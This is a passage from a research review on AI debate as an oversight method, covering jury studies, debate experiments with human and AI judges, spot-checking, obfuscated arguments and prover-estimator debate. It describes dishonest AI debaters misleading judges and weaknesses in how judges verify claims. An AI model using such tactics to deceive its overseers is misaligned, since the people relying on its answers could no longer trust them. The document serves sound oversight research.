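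Both safeguards also relied on an experimenter who knew the right answer, and people need AI debate when no such person is available. The sessions in which the experts exchanged reasons are closer to AI debate. The ally always told the truth and the adversary always lied, so listeners had to decide between two opposing arguments. On easy questions they earned 45 cents, compared with 25 when the experts gave only their recommendations. On hard questions they earned 12 cents, compared with 13. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasoning on hard questions was too difficult for most listeners, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying.

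They also conclude that exchanging reasons closes the gap between weaker and stronger participants, but the evidence for this is weak. When experts had to pay $1 to give a reason, the gap was 11 cents, almost the same as the 12 cents under competition alone. The gap lost statistical significance only because the estimate was less precise.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedures

Courts can have a neutral official look for the facts, which lawyers call an inquisitorial procedure, or have the parties find and present the evidence, which they call an adversarial one. In experiments published in 1975, Thibaut and Walker compared the two and concluded that adversarial procedures were better at establishing facts and countering bias. Participants who could choose between procedures also preferred adversarial ones.

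Later experiments suggest that neither adversarial nor inquisitorial procedures are always better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2010) found that the inquisitorial procedure revealed more hidden facts and led to more accurate decisions when information was private to one party. The adversarial procedure did better when the parties' information was correlated, so that each had some idea of what the other was hiding. Two copies of one AI model that have read the same story are an extreme example of correlated information. A debater whose opponent cannot see its source material would be closer to the case of private information.

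People also seem to compromise when a contest is unresolved. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) looked at cases where the decisive facts never came out, and found that decision makers were more inclined to divide the money equally after an adversarial procedure than after an inquisitorial one. A debate judge who has to name a winner cannot compromise, but one who reports a probability can stay near 50 per cent.

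Compromising can be a poor choice because adversaries select their evidence. Suppose there are five honest estimates of the damage to a building, in thousands of pounds: 10, 12, 13, 14 and 40. Each side presents the estimate that suits it best, so the jury sees only 10 and 40. Splitting the difference gives 25, whereas the average of all five is about 18. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) analyses the trade-off between the two systems. In its model, the parties have the advantage of knowing more, the ideal inquisitor has the advantage of neutrality, and neither system is better in all circumstances.

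### Which debates should benefit

These results suggest that an opponent will help the judge when a false claim is easier to refute convincingly than a true one. A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose the debater with the right answer produces a refutation that convinces the judge with probability *r*, and the debater with the wrong answer does so with probability *f*, independently. The judge sides with whoever has the only convincing refutation, and guesses if both or neither have one. The chance of a correct decision is then

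P(correct) = *r*(1 − *f*) + ½[*rf* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)] = ½ + ½(*r* − *f*)

In a debate about a hidden story, the honest debater might often find a quotation that rules out the wrong answer, while the other side can seldom find one as good. If *r* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.1, the judge is right 80 per cent of the time. In a debate about unfamiliar physics, the honest debater may argue just as well, but a false objection may look nearly as good as a sound one to a judge who cannot follow the details. If *r* stays at 0.7 and *f* rises to 0.6, the judge is right only 55 per cent of the time. Most debates then contain at least one convincing refutation, and nearly half contain two. This could easily leave the judge with the general doubt that Levett and Kovera found in mock jurors.

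The test for sensitisation would also be useful in AI experiments. When one system proposes an answer and another criticises it, researchers could record how often judges accept right and wrong answers, with and without the critic. If a critic reduces acceptance of wrong answers from 60 to 40 per cent but also reduces acceptance of right answers from 80 to 60 per cent, it has made judges more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

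## Whether opposing AI debaters help human judges

Mock jurors who hear two opposing experts mostly come to doubt both. AI debate experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can also check whether debate makes judges more accurate. Debate did not help judges in the first experiments. It helped them a lot in later ones, but mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read.

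### Short written arguments

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to defend right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned a 50-cent bonus when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents for a right one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

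The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could search the whole story during that time. They saw only the story on some questions, the story and extracts on others, and the story, extracts and arguments on the rest. On the half or so of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, the extracts raised judges' accuracy from 68.0 to 73.3 per cent. Adding the arguments did not help, as accuracy with both was 71.7 per cent.

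In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them for at least part of the task. Their distrust resembles the scepticism that opposing experts produce in mock jurors. Workers who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

One possible reason for the failure was that neither writer replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added rebuttals. They chose the 16 best judges from a trial run, gave them up to five minutes for each decision, and let them abstain if they were unsure. With arguments and rebuttals, judges were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent of the time. Without them, judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent of the time. These differences were not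 statistically significant. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more strongly, judges made about the same number of mistakes with and without the arguments.

In both experiments the judges could look for the answer themselves. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges learned little more from the arguments than they could have learned by skimming the story.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

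Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judges had almost no other information, and in 91 per cent of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

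Judges chose correctly in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (*p* = .04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story. Under the scoring rule described earlier, judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who reported 50 per cent at the outset and stopped would score −1, so by this measure consulting a human expert who might be lying was worse on average than not consulting one.

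Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the key evidence. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round, or immediately after changing sides, before either debater could respond to the judge's latest reasoning.

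The comparison was not fully controlled. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and the mix of participants changed in between.

They also tried GPT-4 in both roles and found no detectable difference, with judges right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who did better when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than the right one (74 per cent). An opponent adds little if a single adviser can't mislead the judge. GPT-4 also repeated itself, and 35 per cent of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3 per cent in human debates.

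### AI debaters with a hidden story

A few months later, Khan and colleagues got much better debates from GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a copy of it picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers recruited and trained 30 human judges, then kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best. In the final test, these judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions about hidden stories. GPT-4-Turbo also acted as a judge. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

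| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The 60 per cent figure for human judges without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over it is approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same questions. Judges who could question the debaters were as accurate as those who only read a finished debate.

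These judges had some idea when they were right, whereas the confidence of observers in lie-detection experiments was almost unrelated to their accuracy. People who read a finished debate were at least 75 per cent confident in 65 per cent of their decisions, and 94 per cent of those decisions were correct. Someone who needed reliable answers could therefore discard the less confident decisions and still keep almost two-thirds of the total.

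When human judges got a debate wrong, the usual cause was a weak case for the right answer. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67 per cent of these debates. Sometimes the debater left out a line from the story that would have settled the matter.

### When the judge sees the same material

The judges in these experiments were at a disadvantage only because they could not read the story. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the material but is less capable than the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debater and consultant, and four AI models acted as judges, on nine sets of questions.

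On the three sets with a hidden text, debate was better than letting the judge answer alone, except for the weakest judge. But judges did better still if they simply received the text. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone (*p* = .037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
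- Gemma 7B, the weakest model, did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse.

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro could not benefit from debates between copies of itself. They therefore rely mainly on the other two judges and conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) later found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

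All the judge models are now several generations old, and none of the judges was human. The experiment still raised the question of whether people, despite the earlier human results, would gain anything from a debate without quotations from a hidden text.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on this question with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in each pair over three rounds, in speeches of up to 100 words. The judges were English speakers recruited online, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

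Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers called people who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept roughly equal numbers of each. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They rated their confidence, read a debate about the specific statements and chose again.

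In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (*p* = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy experiment, it was effectively unchanged, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

Most of the improvement in debate came from people who began with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so even after reading a debate they were still more likely to choose the false statement than the true one. The accuracy of grounded judges rose from 62 to 70 per cent. Neither change was significant by itself.

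In another experiment, people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent on their original question. The result was not significantly better than guessing, though it could mean the debate corrected their general belief.

### A small group that began below chance

The main debate result comes from only 92 people, 47 grounded and 45 erroneous. The percentages therefore correspond to 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after it. The standard error of the final figure is

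√(0.576 × 0.424 / 92) ≈ 0.052

and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 47 to 68 per cent. The experiment does not rule out the possibility that judges ended up no better than guessing, or that two-thirds of them would be right in a larger sample.

The evidence that people improved is stronger than the evidence about their final accuracy, because each person answered twice. Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from right to wrong. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3 per cent of the time.

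That calculation favours debate a little, because 54 of the 92 people started with the wrong answer. If debate had only made some people change their minds at random, about 13 or 14 of the 23 changes would have been corrections, and the chance of 19 or more would have been about 1.4 per cent. The low initial accuracy therefore explains some of the improvement but probably not all of it.

Two other groups read a debate and answered alone before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent in one and from 50 to 54 per cent in the other. Across all three groups, 58.6 per cent of the 324 people were right after reading, with a confidence interval of about 53 to 64 per cent. People seem to finish above chance, though the gain is nearer 10 points than 16. Rahman and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment on COVID-19 and climate claims, also found a smaller gain among judges who were more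 accurate at the start.

The advantage over consultancy is less certain. The final scores differ by about 9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −6 to 24. The difference in change from the starting score is larger, at 19 points (interval 2 to 36), but the debate group had more room to improve because it started 10 points lower.

There are also reasons for caution besides sample size. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and dropped more than a quarter of them, some at random to balance the groups and others for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

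### Why hidden-story debates do so much better

Accuracy in the main debate experiment was 57.6 per cent, almost the same as the 56 per cent predicted earlier for people choosing between a lying and a truthful stranger. An accuracy of 57.6 per cent corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.27, compared with about 1.4 and 1.7 for the hidden-story results of 84 and 88 per cent.

The match with 56 per cent may be a coincidence, because that prediction comes from human liars and AI debaters may not give themselves away in the same way. The judges may also have learned something from the arguments, and the confidence interval is wide enough to allow for a sizeable contribution. But a vague impression of which debater was more believable would be enough to explain this result, though not the hidden-story results.

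The obvious difference is that judges in the hidden-story experiments could trust the quotations. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, the honest debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent insists that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and adds, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who remembers Concorde can immediately tell which debater is right, but anyone else sees two confident claims and can't check either.

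In consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, human judges who could not read the story but saw genuine quotations from it were right 74 to 80 per cent of the time, even though the consultant had the wrong answer about half the time. Without quotations, they were right 49 per cent of the time. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with one adviser and 88 per cent with two opposing advisers. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the total gain came with the first adviser. Adding an opponent then gave judges evidence that a single adviser could have withheld.

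Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of quotations directly, using AI judges. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. Judges did best when they saw only quotations. This agrees with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which extracts helped but arguments did not. Human judges also seem to have noticed that quotations were more useful, since 13 of the 16 who gave Khan and colleagues feedback said they relied mostly on them.

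In the refutation model from the discussion of opposing experts, accuracy depends on how much more likely the honest debater is than the dishonest one to give a convincing refutation. An accuracy of 88 per cent requires a gap of 0.76 between the two probabilities, and 57.6 per cent requires a gap of 0.15. The researchers probably widened the gap in the hidden-story experiments by using only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

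Other differences probably contributed. Khan and colleagues' judges had been through a selection process and had weeks of practice. Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly experienced debaters and learned the right answer after each decision. Carro and colleagues' participants judged a single debate with no practice. About half of them began with a false belief about the topic, whereas hardly anyone has a prior opinion about an obscure science fiction story. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the science debates and give half of the judges verified quotations from reference works.

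### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Debate has beaten consultancy in most of these experiments, but Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as probably "a weak baseline to beat" because the consultant has the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge would be right with probability *q* when answering alone, and simply adopts the consultant's answer in a share *t* of cases. The judge's accuracy is then

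½*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*

A judge who knows 80 per cent of the answers, but defers half the time to a consultant who is right half the time, will get only 65 per cent right. If two debaters replace the consultant and their arguments cancel out completely, the judge falls back on what they already know and gets 80 per cent. Debate then appears to be 15 points better than consultancy, although the judge has learned nothing from it. When a judge already knows something about the question, comparing debate with the judge answering alone is therefore a more demanding test.

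If the judge knows nothing, *q* is one half and the formula gives 50 per cent however trusting the judge is. This is close to what happened in Carro and colleagues' consultancies, where 34 of the 80 people changed their answer, but 18 of them abandoned the right answer and 16 the wrong one. They would have needed some ability to tell good advice from bad to do better.

This kind of consultancy is still a sensible worst-case test for anyone worried about dishonest systems. But whether debate appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. When Carro and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between the same pairs of statements, with no debate, it was right 93 per cent of the time. A person who asked that model and believed the answer would have done far better than the people who read debates, who were right 58 per cent of the time. Debate is still useful because it is meant to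 supervise systems that may be dishonest or wrong in ways people can't detect, but 58 per cent is a poor result when an ordinary honest answer is available.

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which an AI adviser picks its own answer, with open debate, in which one AI debater picks an answer and the other must oppose it. On questions without a hidden text or images, the AI picked the correct answer 84 per cent of the time. Judges in open consultancy found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges noticed its mistakes much more often, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

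Whether this trade raises overall accuracy depends on how often the system is right. Let π be the share of questions on which it chooses correctly. If the opponent makes judges reject an extra share *a* of right answers and an extra share *c* of wrong ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − π)*c* − π*a*

If accuracy starts at 84 per cent, *c* must be more than five times *a* for it to rise. Kenton and colleagues found that open debate was no more accurate than open consultancy overall, and less accurate on hidden-text questions.

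For a developer who wants a training signal, how differently a judge treats right and wrong answers may be a better measure than accuracy. If the judge is equally impressed by both, both are rewarded, and training does not push the system to correct its mistakes. Training does so when the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, even if the judge's total score is lower. Open consultancy is the better comparison for someone deciding which answer to believe.

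Another alternative is double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and the two sides don't respond to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges were more accurate with models trained to debate than with models trained as consultants. This was true even with one speech per side, when the two formats look identical to the judge. Training against an opponent apparently improved the speeches themselves.

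### Whether findings about jurors apply to AI judges

Developers will often want AI judges because training requires far more verdicts than people can supply. Carro and colleagues had several models judge their debates, and few of the models became more accurate. The table shows the models' percentage of correct answers before and after reading a debate, when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

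| AI judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and might be persuaded to abandon correct answers. The human judges started near chance. The contrast in the paper's title therefore partly reflects a difference in prior knowledge, and it doesn't show that people are better at judging arguments.

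The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing models to hold either the true or the false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50 per cent. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54 to 61 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50 to 60 per cent. It did not help Claude Sonnet 4, which moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. A model instructed to believe something may not behave like a person who believes it, especially as these models were also instructed to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

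The hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues is a better test of judging ability, because neither people nor GPT-4-Turbo did much better than chance unaided. People were right in 88 per cent of debates and GPT-4-Turbo in 76 per cent. They also differed in how they went wrong:

- People were less confident than their accuracy justified, and GPT-4-Turbo was more confident.
- Swapping the order of the debaters often changed an AI judge's verdict, particularly for weaker models, but had little effect on people.
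- AI judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

Different things may persuade human and AI judges. AI judges rated Claude 2.1 as a much more persuasive debater than GPT-3.5, yet human judges reached very similar results with both. Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 as a judge on 569 debates between people. Its judging improved when they trained it on the correct verdicts alone, but got worse when they trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning.

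People and AI judges share at least one bias, towards longer arguments. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, every ten extra words made people about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges also favoured longer arguments, even when they were weaker. Models may have learned this bias from human writing and ratings.

A weakness found in jurors is a reason to test AI judges for it, but not evidence that they have it. Explanations of jurors' weaknesses that depend on social life, such as reluctance to call someone a liar to their face, are the least likely to apply to AI judges. AI judges may also have weaknesses that no jury study would reveal, such as the strong effect of speaking order on some weaker models. The methods of jury research transfer more easily than its results. Researchers can show a model the same debate twice,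 with one speech lengthened or made to sound more certain the second time, and see whether the verdict changes. Unlike a juror, the model can judge the second version without remembering the first.

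## Checking claims instead of weighing testimony

In everyday life, people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) reviews a series of studies that began in 2002, when Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how. Most had learned the truth from another person, from physical evidence, from a confession, or because the lie contradicted something they already knew. Across the first four studies, 82 per cent of the clues people mentioned were of these types, and 17 per cent concerned how the liar had behaved or spoken while lying.

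One later study got a different result. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, questioned 70 students. When asked how they believed people can detect lies, the students who later described a particular lie named an average of 4.8 behavioural clues and only 0.3 contextual ones, such as physical evidence or a confession. Thinking about a real case made them mention more contextual clues, 1.8 on average, and fewer behavioural ones, 3.1.

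Behaviour may do more to arouse suspicion than to confirm it. In *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, Novotny, Carr and colleagues argue that behaviour prompts people to look for hard evidence. Masip and Sánchez (2019) reanalysed that study's data in *How People Really Suspect Lies*. In one experiment, behaviour played a part in at most 5 per cent of the lies people had discovered, but in 43 to 54 per cent of those they had only suspected. Even for suspected lies, people mentioned other information at least as often as behaviour.

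These studies rely on recall, so they miss lies that people never noticed. Participants are also asked about lies they feel sure of, which favours hard evidence. Experiments in which researchers know the truth avoid both problems and support the same conclusion. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight experiments by Blair and colleagues in which observers who saw only behaviour were right 57 per cent of the time, while those who also had background information were right 75 per cent of the time. In an experiment by Bond and colleagues, people who watched the speakers scored 51 per cent, and people who also knew what each speaker stood to gain by lying scored 76 per cent. A third group knew the incentives but did not see the speakers, and scored 97 per cent, apparently because watching the speakers had distracted the others from much better evidence.

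That evidence would be useless in a debate, since both debaters want to win. But the result resembles Khan and colleagues' finding that AI judges did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

### Details that someone could check

The verifiability approach applies the same idea to the wording of a statement. An analyst counts the details that an investigator could check, such as a card payment, a phone call or a named companion. A liar wants to sound detailed without saying anything that could expose the lie, so he might describe the music in a restaurant and the smell from the kitchen, but not how he paid. In experiments, truth-tellers have tended to give more checkable details than liars, though the two groups overlap.

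An honest person who spent the evening alone at home can offer few checkable details, while a liar who claims to have been at a restaurant can borrow real ones from a visit last week. The method also assumes that speakers worry about being checked. An AI debater could easily produce dozens of precise references if it learned that the judge only counts them.

A judge can catch some fabrication by checking only a sample of details. If the judge checks one detail in ten at random, a speech with ten invented details has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being caught, but a speech with only one has a 10 per cent chance. Spot checks therefore work much better against habitual fabrication than against one well-placed falsehood.

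### Verified quotations

In debates about a story the judge can't see, software marks a quotation as verified if its exact words appear in the story. The judge still has to decide what the quotation proves.

The same method could work with legal documents, computer code or scientific papers. But these sources may themselves be wrong, unlike a story, which is the final authority on its own events.

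### When a few checks make things worse

A judge who can check only a few claims may do worse than one who can check none. In a 2026 experiment, two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents. The debaters could read a page-long description of each continent. The judge could not, but could submit claims to another copy of the model, which had the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows the percentage of debates won by the debater with the wrong answer.

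| Judge | No checks | One check | Two checks | Five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 |

The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from bad checks. In one case it asked the checking model whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the correct reply was "not addressed". The checking model replied "no", which made an honest debater appear to be lying.

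The smaller judge more often chose a claim that was true but irrelevant. When the check confirmed it, the judge concluded that the debater who made it was right about the main question. This is a mistake even if the check is perfect. Suppose such a claim would pass 95 per cent of the time if the debater's answer were right and 90 per cent of the time if it were wrong. A judge who gave the answer a 50 per cent chance of being right before the check should raise that only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent.

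The larger judge was right 98 per cent of the time without any checks, so it had almost no room to improve. With 20 checks, it made no mistakes in 39 debates. The 98 per cent figure is suspiciously high for a judge with no evidence, and the wrong answers may have sounded less plausible. Exact matching of quotations would prevent the first kind of error but not the second. An opponent could help with the second by explaining why a confirmed fact has no bearing on the answer.

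### A critic whose objections the judge can test

A judge who can see all the material can check a claim by working it out. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) and an accompanying paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic makes checking easier. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy of it, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. The two then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. The comparison is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

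The May 2026 paper used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers added mathematics in June. In all three subjects, they could tell whether a solution was right without relying on anyone's opinion of the arguments.

They scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge who accepts everything can look accurate when most solutions are right. For right solutions, the F1 score is

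F1 = 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *FP* the number of wrong ones it accepts, and *FN* the number of right ones it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for wrong solutions. If 60.8 per cent of solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8 per cent but a macro-F1 of only .378.

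The table gives the macro-F1 scores. In the "solution only" column, the judge saw no speeches. In the "critic's opening" column, it saw the solution and the critic's first statement.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | .719 | .766 | .896 | .906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | .621 | .615 | .761 | .773 |
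| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | .661 | .692 | .846 | .833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | .789 | .777 | .773 | .791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | .729 | .741 | .752 | .739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | .641 | .535 | .709 | .690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | .750 | .682 | .727 | .746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | .625 | .541 | .625 | .575 |

On logic and code, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. When the judge was given simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code fell to about 7 points.

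In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than without it, and rejected right solutions about as often. Opposing experts mostly make mock jurors doubt good and bad evidence alike, but this critic made its judges doubt wrong solutions in particular.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge also has to treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. If the critic says that a program crashes on an empty list, a judge who checks the claim will trace what the program does with that input, while a judge who treats it as testimony will note that the critic has raised a concern and then decide whom to believe.

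To measure this, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. The judges in the three successful pairings did so in at least 91 per cent of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67 per cent of consultancies and 53 per cent of debates. These two judges seem to have left some of the checking to the critic, although their critics were hardly better than they were.

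The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it cannot separate the conditions from each other or from the models' general ability. The June results also cast doubt on how well even the successful judges checked. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified correctly) was .875 when the critic was right and .466 when the critic was wrong. The problems the critic got wrong were probably harder, which explains some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

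A judge who copies a better-informed critic will do well as long as the critic is honest. The critic in this set-up was free to agree with the proposer and was not rewarded in training for misleading anyone. A commenter on the June results objected that the set-up was closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial.

The same reader suspected that macro-F1 made debate look better than it was, because judges who divide their verdicts more evenly score higher on it. By ordinary accuracy, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller but still significant: about 11 points in both logic pairings, 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing on code, and, on mathematics, 5.0 for gpt-oss and 2.5 for the larger Qwen pairing.

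More seriously, the proposer's speeches sometimes lowered the judge's score. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored .750 when it saw only the solution, .682 when it heard the proposer's defense, and .746 when a critic also took part. The critic therefore only offset the effect of the proposer's defense. On logic and code, the three successful pairings beat the solution-only score by 15 to 19 points, which is better evidence that the critic helped.

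Rebuttals added nothing detectable in those three pairings. Judges gave the same verdict after the critic's first statement as after the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore save money by asking for only one critique. This may not hold for a critic rewarded for winning, since it could invent an objection that the proposer would have no chance to answer.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond tasks with a definite answer. A single input that crashes a program proves the program wrong, but a criticism of a research plan is rarely as conclusive, so the judge may have to go back to weighing opinions.

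### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Checking also fails when nobody knows which step to check. Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but cannot tell which step is wrong. If the opponent challenges a step at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the step is sound, in which case the challenge will make the argument look stronger.

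Suppose the judge can check ten steps of a 100-step argument and starts out thinking the argument is as likely to be sound as flawed. All ten steps will pass if the argument is sound, but they will also pass 90 per cent of the time if it has one flaw. After ten passes, the judge should therefore be 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent, sure that the argument is sound. Reaching 95 per cent would take 95 checks, almost as many as checking every step.

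The judge cannot reject every long argument, because many true conclusions need one. But even when a 100-step argument is sound, the opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge is 99 per cent sure of each step and treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that a factor exists, but finding it could take any computer too long to be feasible. Halving the range worked in the earlier example of counting primes because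 the honest debater knew which half contained the mistake, but here neither debater knows which range contains the factor.

The problem also arose outside cryptography, in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran with people. Debaters managed to build such arguments for every question used. Cross-examination does not help, because the dishonest debater can define every term clearly and answer every question consistently without knowing where the flaw is.

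### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for this problem, no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One system, the prover, makes and defends a claim. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer "yes" is correct.
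2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that together decide it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover gains if these new probabilities show an error in the direction it named, and loses if they show the opposite.
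5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, normally the one where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the last one, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator was from that verdict.

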